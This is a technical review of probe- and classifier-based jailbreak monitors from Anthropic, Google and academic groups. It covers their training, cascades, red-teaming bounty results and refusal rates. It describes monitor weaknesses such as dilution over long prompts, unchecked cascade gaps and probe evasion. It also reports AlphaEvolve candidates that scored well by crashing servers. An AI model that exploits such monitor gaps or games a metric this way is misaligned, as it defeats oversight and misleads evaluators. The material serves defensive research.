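| YuFeng-XGuard | Finished answer | 22.1% / 10.6% | 11.7% / 12.9% |
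| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Every token | 17.2% / 28.4% | 8.6% / 19.4% |
| FreoStream without forecasts | Every token | 12.0% / 28.7% | 6.5% / 20.9% |
| FreoStream | Every token | 12.5% / 7.2% | 6.4% / 9.4% |

The forecasts cut wrongful refusals by half or more and barely changed how often the attacks succeeded. A wrongful refusal rate of 7.2% is still high for a service, although the requests used to measure it were chosen because they sound alarming.

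FreoStream's lower attack success comes from training the base guard further, using token labels from a larger guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to combining two gradients, $g_s$ from the labelled tokens and $g_r$ from the forecasting examples. They keep only the part of $g_r$ that lies along $g_s$ and add it to $g_s$, so the sum also lies along $g_s$. For example, if $g_s = (3, 4)$ and $g_r = (5, 0)$, the kept part is (1.8, 2.4) and the sum is (4.8, 6.4), or 1.6 times $g_s$. The forecasting examples therefore only change the size of each update to the base guard, so most of the gain probably comes from the extra training on labelled tokens.

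Wang and colleagues say the running time is comparable to the original streaming guard's, because the forecast runs while the answering model continues to write. So more of a harmful answer can appear before the second verdict arrives, unless the service holds the text back.

### Diffusion language models

Some newer models, called masked diffusion models, start with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fill in many at a time over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. They therefore have activations for every position in the answer before they have chosen a single word. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) uses these activations in a detector called ReFuse, which combines the scores of two linear probes, one for the average activation of the prompt and one for that of the blank answer. On LLaDA-8B, attacks of nine kinds succeeded 63.3% of the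 time without a defence, 11.3% with the prompt probe alone and 3.3% with ReFuse. The answer probe helped most against DIJA, a jailbreak family designed for diffusion models, which succeeded 63.4% of the time against the prompt probe and 8.6% against ReFuse. Refusals averaged below 1% on ordinary questions but rose from 12.2% to 15.6% on XSTest. ReFuse needs one extra forward pass over the prompt, which adds little computation compared with the many steps of writing an answer. It did worse on Dream-7B, where one jailbreak family still succeeded 87.2% of the time. An attacker who could see ReFuse's score and revise each prompt accordingly had succeeded on 11.1% of the harmful goals after nine rounds. Hazimeh and colleagues did not test attackers who use the probes' gradients.

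## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a probe as the first screen

Researchers developed Kelp, AERIC and ReFuse on open models and tested them on public datasets. Anthropic has run a similar monitor, a linear probe that scores every token, on real conversations with Claude. It has published figures that academic groups can rarely obtain, such as refusal rates on live traffic and the results of attackers it paid to try to break the system.

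Anthropic turned to probes to save computation. In early 2025 it had introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which are external classifiers trained on synthetic conversations. A language model writes these conversations from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not help with. These rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), the original classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation.

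### How large a classifier a probe can replace

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to detect requests for help with biological weapons by reusing computation the chat model already does. They used the largest of several related Claude 3 models and trained their detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. For comparison, they turned the smaller models into external classifiers, which cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the largest model. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 altered versions of dangerous biological questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked earlier classifiers.

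Ordinary AUROC barely reflects recall at low false-positive rates, so the study used a modified version. It measures the area under the curve with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The two detectors described earlier had ordinary AUROCs that differed by less than 0.01, although one reached 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.05% and the other only at 1%. If both stay at 90% recall up to a false-positive rate of 10%, their log-scale scores are 0.90 and 0.45, where a perfect detector scores 1.

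The simplest probe in the study averages the activations over all tokens, so a short harmful passage can have little effect on the result for a long prompt. Another version estimates the probability of harm at each token and smooths these scores as AERIC does, but gives the new score and the previous average equal weight. The prompt's score is the highest value that this running average reaches. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row score 0.9 and the rest 0.05. The average score over all tokens is about 0.06, but the running average rises to 0.79 after three of the harmful tokens and to 0.90 after ten.

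Cunningham and colleagues also tried adding a question about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then using a probe to read the model's activations at the end of that question. To build a more powerful detector, they retrained a copy of the model's final layer to answer the question and left the original layer unchanged for normal use.

| Detector | Assumed extra computation | Performance beside external classifiers |
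|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Below the classifier that costs 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between those that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between those that cost 2% and 9% |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | Level with or slightly above the one that costs 25% |

Most of the compute estimates are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential. Retraining two, four, eight or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. On prompts like those in the training data, the retrained layers had much higher losses than fully trained classifiers that scored equally well on the test. Cunningham and colleagues think starting from a larger model helps the retrained layers generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

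They then used the cheap detectors as the first stage of a cascade. If the first stage costs $C_1$ and passes a share $f$ of harmless prompts to a second stage that costs $C_2$, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

For example, if a probe uses 0.1% of the chat model's compute and passes 5% of prompts to a classifier as large as the chat model, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1% of the chat model's compute. The study found that the running-average probe or the retrained layer could reduce the compute needed more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy.

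However, none of the attackers had targeted these detectors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be less robust than external classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. A cascade adds another risk because the stronger classifier never checks prompts that the first stage has confidently passed as harmless.

### Why the monitor reads both sides

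The 2025 study covered only prompts. The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also monitors the answer.

Anthropic's original system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and the answer classifier didn't see the prompt. An answer can look harmless on its own even when the prompt makes its real subject clear. The new exchange classifier therefore checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the whole exchange as context.

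This worked better in red-teaming but used 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read the answers. Anthropic then put a smaller external classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, in front to read every exchange and escalate only about 10% of the traffic to the main one. Together with a more efficient main classifier and other engineering changes, this cut the compute by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of what remained. A probe on Claude's own activations could do the same screening with almost no extra compute.

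### Training a probe to wait for the harm

The probe joins the activations from all layers at the current token into one long vector and computes the logit $z_t$, its score before conversion to a probability. During training, the probe averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token has a logit of 20 and the other 15 have −4, the average is −2.5, so the single spike doesn't count as harm. Sixteen tokens at 2 give an average of 2, which does count as harm. In use, the probe takes an exponential running average instead, so that the software has to store only one number between tokens.

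The training labels say only whether an exchange as a whole is harmful, which creates the problem that Kelp solves by penalising changes in the score. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences, after which one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by how harmful the probe currently thinks it is:

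$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the usual logistic regression loss. The temperature $\tau$, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

If an exchange has smoothed logits of −3, −2 and 3 at three positions, the weights are 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991, so almost all of the loss comes from the last position.

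| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.74 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 1.07 | 3.02 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to give the opening low scores and the harmful part a high one. Equal weights would penalize the low scores, while softmax weights hardly do. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end would have blocked a good answer, and softmax weights nearly triple the loss compared with equal weights.

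Scoring every position of a harmful exchange as harmless still produces a high loss, because the weights always add up to 1. With a logit of −3 at all three positions, the loss is 3.05. Training can reduce it by raising the score at a single position, which tends to be the one with the clearest signs of harm.

Probes trained without smoothing or without softmax weights missed more of the recorded attacks than probes trained with both, and those trained with neither did worst. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over much shorter or longer windows. Probes that read fewer layers also did worse.

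### Checking the cost estimate

The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that a probe needs 377,000 operations per token is for an open model, Gemma 3 27B. With $L$ layers and activations of $d$ numbers, a probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or $2Ld$ operations. They assumed 46 layers and 4,096 numbers:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

The external classifier in the comparison, Gemma 3 4B, needs about 8 billion operations per token, counting two per parameter. That is about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs.

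The dimensions given for the larger model, Gemma 3 27B, are wrong. It has 62 layers with activations of 5,376 numbers, according to Ji (2025) in *Gemma explained*, a Google guide to the architecture. The incorrect layer count may come from the previous generation's Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers according to *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). With the correct figures, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token, 77% more than the estimate.

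The estimate for the classifier is about right. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.9 billion text parameters for the 4B model, which comes to 7.8 billion operations at two operations per parameter. Leaving out the vocabulary table, which a classifier barely needs, reduces this to 6.4 billion. So the classifier needs roughly 10,000 to 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, about half the original ratio.

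The mistake makes no practical difference to a cascade's total compute. If the probe escalates 5.5% of tokens to the 4-billion-parameter classifier, the classifier uses an average of 440 million operations per token of traffic. The probe's 667,000 operations are about 0.15% of the total.

### Seven thousand recorded attacks

Before deploying the probe, Anthropic compared it with external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to extract information about such weapons. No classifier had been trained on exchanges from the same red-teamers. Anthropic set each detector's threshold so that it refused only 0.1% of conversations in WildChat.

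The probe, which read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, let fewer attacks succeed than the smaller external classifier. It almost matched the larger one, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. This looks better than the 2025 result, in which the best probes performed much worse than a classifier that used a quarter as much compute as the chat model. The new training method, the use of all layers and the access to answers could each have contributed. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers, and the paper doesn't report how much more often.

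With the probe, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This figure may understate how many attacks the probe missed, because an attack that produced no harmful answer counted as a failure even if the probe didn't flag it. An attack also counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the success rate look too low.

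Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two external classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute. This seems to be because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. Their rankings of the attacks were less alike than those of the two external classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

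The researchers chose the weight for each pair of detectors on the same exchanges they used for the test, which slightly inflates the combinations' measured performance. Equal weights for the probe and the Haiku classifier did almost as well, so this hardly affects the main result. A bigger limitation is that the red-teamers had written their attacks against other systems and had no chance to adapt them to the probe.

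### How the two stages share a decision

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses exchanges with a final score above 1. A harmless chemistry question might get 3 from the probe and −5 from the classifier, for a final score of −0.6, so Claude can continue. An attack with scores of 2 and 4 gets a final score of 2.9, so the system stops the answer.

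Because the probe's score counts in the final decision, the classifier can't easily override a very high score. But if the score stays below the first threshold, the exchange never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have flagged it as harmful. Combining two detectors that make different mistakes therefore helps only with exchanges whose probe scores reach that threshold.

Anthropic reduced this risk by setting the probe's threshold low. During December 2025, it ran the system in a shadow deployment, scoring production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. A cascade like the one Google uses for Gemini instead escalates only the cases its probe is uncertain about.

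The compute savings are close to what one would expect from the earlier cascade, which used 27.8% as much compute as Anthropic's original pair of classifiers. Replacing the cascade's first-stage classifier with a probe that needs almost no compute removes 77% of that, leaving 6.4% of the original pair's compute. Escalating 5.5% of the traffic instead of about 10% lowers this to 3.5%, the figure in the paper. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

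### More refusals than the earlier cascade

Cunningham and colleagues compare four red-teamed systems. They call a weakness high-risk if one jailbreak strategy gets useful answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. An answer counts as useful if it contains at least half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
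|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe uses by far the least compute, but it refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. That is about 140 more refusals per million queries, an increase of 39%. Part of the reason may be that the probe tends to flag harmless scientific questions.

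The paper and Anthropic's summary emphasise a different comparison, with the 0.38% refusal rate from the original Constitutional Classifiers paper by Sharma and colleagues (2025). Anthropic calls the change from that rate an 87% drop. Anthropic's more recent version of that design, the one in the table, refused 0.073%, and the drop from there is about 32%. The systems screened traffic at different times, so differences in what users were asking could account for some of the gap in either comparison.

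A refusal rate of 0.05% is still very low for a jailbreak detector. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested would stop 20 times as many harmless prompts and miss more than half of the jailbreaks. But those detectors covered many kinds of harm, while Anthropic's covers only a few kinds of weapons. Very few ordinary conversations come close to that subject, so false alarms are much easier to avoid.

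### One weakness in 198,000 attempts

The paper concludes that the system with the probe is the most robust of the four, because red-teamers found only 0.005 high-risk weaknesses per 1,000 attempts. The numbers are too small to support this. If the system were exactly as weak as the earlier cascade, the expected number of weaknesses in 198,000 attempts would be

$$\lambda = 198{,}000 \times \frac{5}{569{,}000} \approx 1.74$$

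If weaknesses turn up independently at a constant rate, the probability of finding one or none is

$$P(0\text{ or }1) = e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) \approx 0.48$$

A system no better than the earlier cascade would therefore do this well about half the time. Even at the rate for the original pair of classifiers, red-teamers would find one weakness or none about 12% of the time. To lower the earlier cascade's chance of doing this well to 5%, Anthropic would have needed about 540,000 attempts with only one weakness found.

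The number of attempts is also a rough measure of effort. The 198,000 attempts took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 per hour, so people probably submitted many of them with scripts. Thousands of small variations on one failed idea are much weaker evidence of robustness than the same number of separate ideas. To leave out people who used their access for other purposes, Anthropic counted only attempts from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. A weaker system would refuse fewer queries, so the same filter could exclude some real attackers if applied to it.

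The tests also used different underlying models. The original classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the first cascade protected Claude Opus 4, and the system with the probe protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that refuses more by itself makes any classifier look better. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is, but they argue this only for the first two systems.

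Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions. It also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for jailbreaks that worked on every question, and gave participants the old questions and their marking schemes for practice. These changes should have made attackers more effective, so a direct comparison with the two earlier systems may understate how good the cascades are. The changes don't help compare the cascades with each other, because both were tested under them.

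Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the single weakness took 30 hours to find, the longest time to a first success for any of the systems. That figure reflects one person's experience, and the shortest time tends to fall as people find more weaknesses, so the comparison favors a system with only one on record.

The more meaningful result is that nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Participants had weeks of combined working time and a large financial incentive, and they attacked the real system, including its probe. Few other detectors that read activations have been through a comparable test. However, participants had no access to Claude's weights, so the result doesn't show how well the system would resist attackers who can compute the probe's score.

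A universal jailbreak may still exist for the system with the probe. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the earlier cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The paper reports no results from similar expert testing of the system with the probe.

Anthropic also claims that probes are harder to fool because attackers can trick a model's output more easily than its internal activations. The red-teaming tested the probe and the classifier together, so it can't establish this. Attackers have evaded probes on open models almost completely, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found on Vicuna. Anthropic's probe may well be harder to evade in practice because it is better trained and its attackers knew less, but other probes wouldn't necessarily share those advantages.

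During development, Anthropic found that bugs in the software around the detectors could let harmful requests through, just as a jailbreak would. It now recommends testing the system from end to end.

### What protects later Claude models

The design was still in use in the summer of 2026. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Opus 5, released that July, as a probe that screens activations across all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. By then, the probe's scope had expanded from weapons of mass destruction to include cyberattacks.

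Keeping false alarms low is much harder on this subject, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters were strict enough to react to the question "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a new classifier that blocked a known way past the model's cyber safeguards in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms.

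Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, says that the company chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger cyber abilities, and that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests. The classifiers caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, describes a similar, temporary margin. Both cards report that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the most serious kind.

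By November, Anthropic had loosened the filters again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a drop of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. When the classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers it, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a flat refusal would. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocks alone isn't enough to confirm that, because a less sensitive detector would also block fewer requests.

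Anthropic has also added a slower check that reuses Claude's computation in another way. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation in a few words. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and keeps the intermediate results in memory. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These detection rates don't account for harmful conversations that both the method and the stronger classifier missed.

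That false-positive rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the probe and classifier refused in total. Self-assessment would therefore be a poor tool for blocking. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic uses it only to mark conversations for later investigation, while the real-time safeguards still do the blocking. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

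## Google's probes for cyber misuse of Gemini

Google also runs probes on the models it offers to the public. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described probes they had developed to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the model's input, which may be a single prompt or a conversation of several turns, while Anthropic's probe also follows the answer.

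Defenders often ask for the same things as attackers, and even ordinary coding requests can look like attacks. The test data therefore included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. Security experts chose and labelled these questions and the short attacks.

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on 3,175 examples, only 41 of which were attacks spread over several turns. The probes take their input from one layer, halfway through the model. To imitate the changes a detector encounters in use, the researchers took ordinary traffic from one Google product for training and from another for testing. They set the thresholds on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested the probes on coding prompts.

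### A short request in a million tokens

The largest change between training and testing was in length. All the training examples were short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000. Each was almost entirely code, with one short request that was either harmful or harmless.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can hardly notice such a request. Suppose that 50 tokens in a prompt of 100,000 score +5 and all the others score −1. The average is

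$$\frac{50\times 5 - 99{,}950\times 1}{100{,}000} \approx -0.997$$

which is almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful tokens at all. The highest average of any ten tokens in a row, however, is +5.

Taking the maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more places where harmless text can score high by chance. Suppose each ten-token window of harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold. If the windows were independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. Real windows overlap and resemble their neighbours, so the rate for the longer prompt would be lower than 59%, but still far higher than for the shorter one.

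### Attention, MultiMax and rolling means

All the probes in the study except the linear ones begin with a small neural network that turns each token's activation into a vector $y_j$ of 100 numbers. These probes differ in how they combine the vectors into one score. The attention probe has $H$ heads and adds up their results. Each head takes a weighted average of the tokens' scores, like the probe McKenzie and colleagues used, and has its own learned vectors, $v_h$ for computing the scores and $q_h$ for computing the weights.

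The weights help with moderately long prompts, but enough unimportant tokens can still outweigh the important ones. Suppose a single head gives each of the 50 harmful tokens 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones have 84% of the total weight, and the result is about +4.0. In the prompt of 100,000 tokens, they have less than 5%, and the result is −0.7.

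The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but one odd token is now enough to raise the score. The rolling-mean attention probe is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. For a single head, this is

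$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

In the example, any window entirely within the harmful passage averages +5, however long the prompt is. A single odd token has less influence than in MultiMax, unless the head gives it nearly all the weight in its window. The researchers chose this design, with ten heads, for their further experiments.

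The next table gives the share of long attacks that each probe missed and the share of ordinary prompts that it wrongly flagged.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
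| MultiMax | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling-mean attention (selected) | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

The miss rates in this table are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the averaging linear probe missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the selected probe seven. With so few prompts, the selected probe's true miss rate could be from about 1% to 6%, but its advantage over the other two is far too large to be chance. The attention probe flagged none of the long ordinary prompts and missed most of the attacks, which contradicts one statement in the paper that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts.

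Google tested a linear probe that used the highest running average, the method Anthropic's researchers tried in 2025. It caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. This result doesn't carry over to Anthropic's later probe, because that probe was trained differently and covers different subjects.

None of these designs needs much memory, even for a million tokens. An attention probe can update its average $A_n$ after each token without storing the earlier ones:

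$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(v\cdot y_{n+1} - A_n), \qquad \beta_{n+1} = \frac{e^{q\cdot y_{n+1}}}{\sum_{j\le n+1} e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

Suppose the average is −1 and the tokens so far have a total weight of 9. If a new token has a weight of 1 and a score of +5, then $\beta$ is 0.1 and the average rises to −0.4. Dilution happens because the total weight keeps growing, so each new token moves the average less. A rolling-mean probe only has to remember the last ten tokens and the highest window average so far.

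### Training on long prompts costs 22 times as much

An alternative is to include long prompts in the training data. When Kramár and colleagues did this with an ordinary attention probe, it missed only 1.34% of the long attacks. The attention probe's failure in the table therefore comes from training only on short prompts.

But this made training 22 times as expensive. Google doesn't publish the size of Gemini's activations, but if each token's activations at one layer were 4,096 two-byte numbers, a million tokens would take up about 8 gigabytes per layer. The researchers couldn't fit the whole training set in their processors' memory, so they had to keep moving parts of it in and out. The increase may be acceptable to a company that trains a probe once, since the original cost was small, but it matters more to someone who wants to try thousands of designs or retrain the probe for every new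 model.

### Results for each kind of test

Kramár and colleagues compare detectors by the same weighted error that they use to set thresholds. The published totals fit the formula

$$E = \frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,F_{\text{security}} + 5\,M}{57}$$

where $F_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the average false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, $F_{\text{security}}$ is the average on harmless security questions and conversations, and $M$ is the average miss rate over the five sets of attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers also tested as an external classifier by prompting it to judge each request, the three averages are 0.5%, 16.9% and 11.5%, and the weighted error is 2.04%.

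These weights allow more false alarms than they appear to. In the earlier example of a million prompts with 100 attacks, catching one more attack offsets about 1,000 more false alarms in the formula.

The table's first four rows give false-positive rates and the next five give miss rates. "Rolling, MultiMax" is a probe that the researchers trained with rolling means but used with a simple maximum.

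| Test data | Weight | Attention probe | Selected probe | Rolling, MultiMax | AlphaEvolve probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | 50 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 50 | 0.0% | 1.23% | 1.85% | 1.72% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions | 2 | 10.07% | 6.71% | 12.75% | 5.37% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
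| Harmless security conversations | 2 | 3.28% | 11.48% | 11.48% | 6.56% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| Short attacks | 5 | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.12% | 9.74% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Long attacks | 5 | 87.88% | 3.03% | 1.73% | 4.76% | 6.06% | 13.42% |
| Attacks over several turns | 5 | 35.91% | 26.25% | 22.01% | 32.05% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Published jailbreaks | 5 | 2.40% | 2.41% | 3.58% | 11.28% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
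| Automated red-teaming | 5 | 43.39% | 42.46% | 22.97% | 27.61% | 20.65% | 33.87% |
| Weighted error | | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.50% | 2.53% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

In the paper's table, the rolling probe with MultiMax has a weighted error of 2.50%. This is lower than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but higher than the errors of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that the probe outperforms all the language-model classifiers. The paper also makes a fairer claim, that the best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

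The ranking also depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. By that measure, the selected probe scored 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. The stricter threshold behind the probe's score let through 70% of the red-teaming prompts, and the researchers changed the weights because misses were so frequent. The probe did better under the old weights partly because the researchers could adjust its threshold to suit the formula, while Flash and Pro gave only a verdict.

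Chance makes the comparison even less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Flash, calculated from the published rates, is roughly 1.7% to 2.4%. The error bars for the probes show how much the result would change if the researchers trained another 100 copies from different random starting points and again picked the best on the validation data. They don't include variation from the choice of test prompts, which would add about 0.4 percentage points in either direction for the selected probe. One more false alarm among the 812 long ordinary prompts would raise that probe's weighted error by 0.05 percentage points.

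The study shows that the new designs beat the old ones. In simulated repeats of the training and selection, the selected probe had a lower error than the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time and a lower error than both linear probes every time. It beat the other two leading probes about half the time. The choice of design also mattered much more than luck in training. Picking the best of 100 copies typically lowered the error by 0.3 points compared with the median copy, while the best design's error was nearly 4 points lower than the averaging linear probe's.

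At a false-positive rate of 0.7%, Google's probe would wrongly flag 7,000 prompts per million. That rate is far above the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the short ordinary prompts in Google's test were all about coding, which is closer to cyberattacks than most conversations are. But the false-positive rate is a good reason not to let the probe block requests by itself at this threshold.

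### Letting a language model design the probe

Kramár and colleagues also automated the search for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs.

Early on, the search arrived at MultiMax by itself, with learned weights for the heads instead of a plain sum. The final design keeps each feature's highest and lowest values across the prompt, so a strong signal in either direction can affect the result. It also has learned gates that strengthen or weaken each feature.

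The search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one, according to the search's own measure of test error. In the main comparison, the error fell by only 28%, from 3.53% to 2.53%. The researchers think some of the apparent progress was luck, because a search that tries thousands of programs will favour those that happened to get a good random start. They reduced this effect by training each candidate several times.

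None of the probes trained on long prompts, but the score that AlphaEvolve tried to improve included errors on some of them. This gave its designs an advantage on the long-prompt tests that the rolling-mean probe did not have in the same form. As a check, the researchers trained the same designs on public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news, using an open model, Gemma 2 9B. The AlphaEvolve designs had a median AUROC of about 0.98, as did the ordinary attention probe. The new designs seem to help mainly when prompts in use are much longer than those in training.

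Late in the search, the programs began to contain odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the researchers attribute to one of their instructions asking for crazy ideas. A more serious problem appeared when they used AlphaEvolve to improve their automated attacks. Some candidates scored well by crashing the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a success. The researchers changed the scoring to count it as a failure. They advise others to run small searches first and to check metrics that the search isn't optimizing.

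### Deferring the uncertain cases

Since a probe costs almost nothing and a language model is often more accurate, Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. If the probe's score is $s$, the decision is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2\\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2\end{cases}$$

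Unlike Anthropic's cascade, this one leaves clear cases at both ends to the probe, and the language model alone decides those in between.

Such a cascade can be more accurate than the probe or the language model alone. Suppose six prompts have probe scores of −6, −4, −1, 1, 4 and 6, and the third, fifth and sixth are harmful. With a single threshold at 0, the probe misclassifies the prompts at −1 and 1. The language model wrongly flags the harmless prompt at −4 but classifies the rest correctly. With thresholds at −2 and 2, the cascade sends only the two middle prompts to the language model and classifies all six correctly.

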